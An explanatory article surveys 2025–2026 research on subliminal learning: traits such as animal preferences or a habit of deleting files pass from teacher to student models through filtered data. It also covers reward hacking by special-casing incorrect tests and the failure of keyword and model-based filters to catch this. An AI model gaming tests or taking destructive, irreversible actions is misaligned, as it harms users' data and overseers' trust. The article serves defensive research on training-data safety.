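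*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates answers with a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains the model as though it had given those answers to a prompt that permits misbehavior. This kept models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests. The prompt used to generate a stored run can therefore matter as much as the run's outcome, but a memory bank or training set that keeps only the task and the solution loses the prompt.

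### Traits in data that show no sign of them

A person who read the reasoning in the reward-hacking experiment could find the suspicious passages. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, data passes on a trait even though a reader would find no sign of the trait in it.

Researchers start with two copies of a model. They give one copy, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and train the other copy, the student, on them. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names owls more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy.

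van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It also worked with other preferences and with chess moves in place of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump. The results varied, and some animals became less popular after training on their own numbers. A simple classifier could barely tell the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

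A list such as "412, 533, 654" contains no reasoning, so the problem isn't a reasoning flaw. The list makes no false claim and applies no rule outside its scope, so an expert would have no reason to reject it. The refund agent's lesson to count 30 days from purchase is false and could mislead any model, whereas the number lists mainly affect students that share the teacher's starting weights. One possible explanation is that training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student also picks up behavior that the outputs never show.

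### Filtering an agent's runs for deletion

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit can spread through an agent's plans. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as listing folders. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. A typical remaining plan was to record load test results with the report tool.

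The student then faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student. In the multi-step test, the agent could investigate before it acted.

| Student trained on | Chose a destructive action first, single step | Destroyed something, multi-step |
|---|---|---|
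| Nothing (the original model) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plans from a teacher trained on unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Plans from a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Filtered plans from the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Some of the single-step increase came from training on short, decisive plans of any kind, since students of harmless teachers also became more destructive. In the multi-step test, those students stayed much closer to the original model. The effect varied a lot between training runs. In the single-step test, three students of the deleting teacher chose destructive actions 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time.

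A stricter check, in which a model was told to flag any hint of deletion, removed only 1 of 1,200 plans, and the habit still spread. The keyword filter may have added a signal of its own. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the harmless teachers', so some tasks disappeared from the training set. A reviewer checking the remaining plans one at a time can't see this pattern. The missing tasks can't be the full explanation, because the habit also spread in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

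### When subliminal learning fails

Ministral-8B showed almost none of the effect in van der Weijden and colleagues' tests. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of topics. The deletion habit that Dang and colleagues studied also spread from Llama to Qwen in two of three training runs.

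Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on the training method. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The preferences they tested spread best with a moderate number of additional weights and did not spread when they trained the whole model.

The effect also depended on using the same prompt in training and testing. After one round of training, Qwen named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the training prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. This is a strong reason not to expect subliminal learning in every training run. But the reproduction and the deletion experiment both relied on LoRA, which is widely used, so developers who train agents with it can't dismiss the risk.

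### What content filters can and can't do

For the reward-hacking data, a filter applied to the reasoning could at least find the passages about passing tests. Azarbal predicted that halving such mentions would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, but had not tested this. With subliminal learning, a developer may have to check where the data came from. A model that trains on its own runs has the same starting weights as the teacher, which is the riskiest case. The danger arises when a prompt or extra training gave the copy that produced the runs an unwanted trait.

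The validator can also be a source of such traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, scored by a model judge with a hidden preference. The student still picked up the preference from how the judge ranked texts unrelated to that preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's. Related models also share mistakes, so there are two reasons to use a judge from a different family.

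Dang and colleagues recommend testing how the teacher and the student behave instead of relying on inspection of the training data. The choice of tests matters because their deletion-prone student did about as well as the original model on general knowledge and mathematics, and usually obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited deletion. It showed the habit of deleting when the instructions left the choice open.
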